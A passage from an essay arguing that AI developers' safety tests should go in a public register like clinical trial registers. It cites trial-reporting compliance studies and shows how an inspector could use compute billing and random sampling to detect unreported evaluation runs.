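Drug trials are subject to stricter disclosure rules than any of these. In the United States, researchers must enter most trials beyond the earliest phase in a public register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, and must generally report the results there within a year of finishing. Regulators can fine them more than $10,000 a day if they don't comply.

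A legal duty to report clinical trial results evidently still leaves many unreported when nobody enforces it. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for 41% of them and at all for 64%, and regulators had not yet fined anyone. Companies did better than universities and hospitals. The same was true in Europe, where commercial sponsors had posted results for 68% of the trials that were due and non-commercial sponsors for 11% (Goldacre and colleagues, 2018).

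The trial register let DeVito and colleagues identify each of the 1,523 trials with no results and see who was responsible, without a leak, a lawsuit or an invitation from the sponsor. No one can draw up a similar list of unreported safety tests for any AI developer. Even a poorly enforced register of safety tests would let outsiders list the unreported ones instead of guessing about them.

Because a developer can run a test in an afternoon and not register it, an inspector would have to compare a register of AI tests with records that the developer creates for other reasons, a check that drug trials mostly don't need. For example, large evaluations use computing time. If the registered runs account for 10,000 hours but the evaluation team was billed for 13,000, the inspector can ask about the difference.

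With a complete log, the inspector could check a random sample of runs against what the developer had reported. If the developer had left out 5% of the runs it should have disclosed, a sample of 59 would include at least one missing run 95% of the time. But if only one run out of 18,000 was missing from the report, a sample of that size would include it about 0.3% of the time. To find a single suppressed result, the inspector would do better to sort the log by score and check the worst results first.
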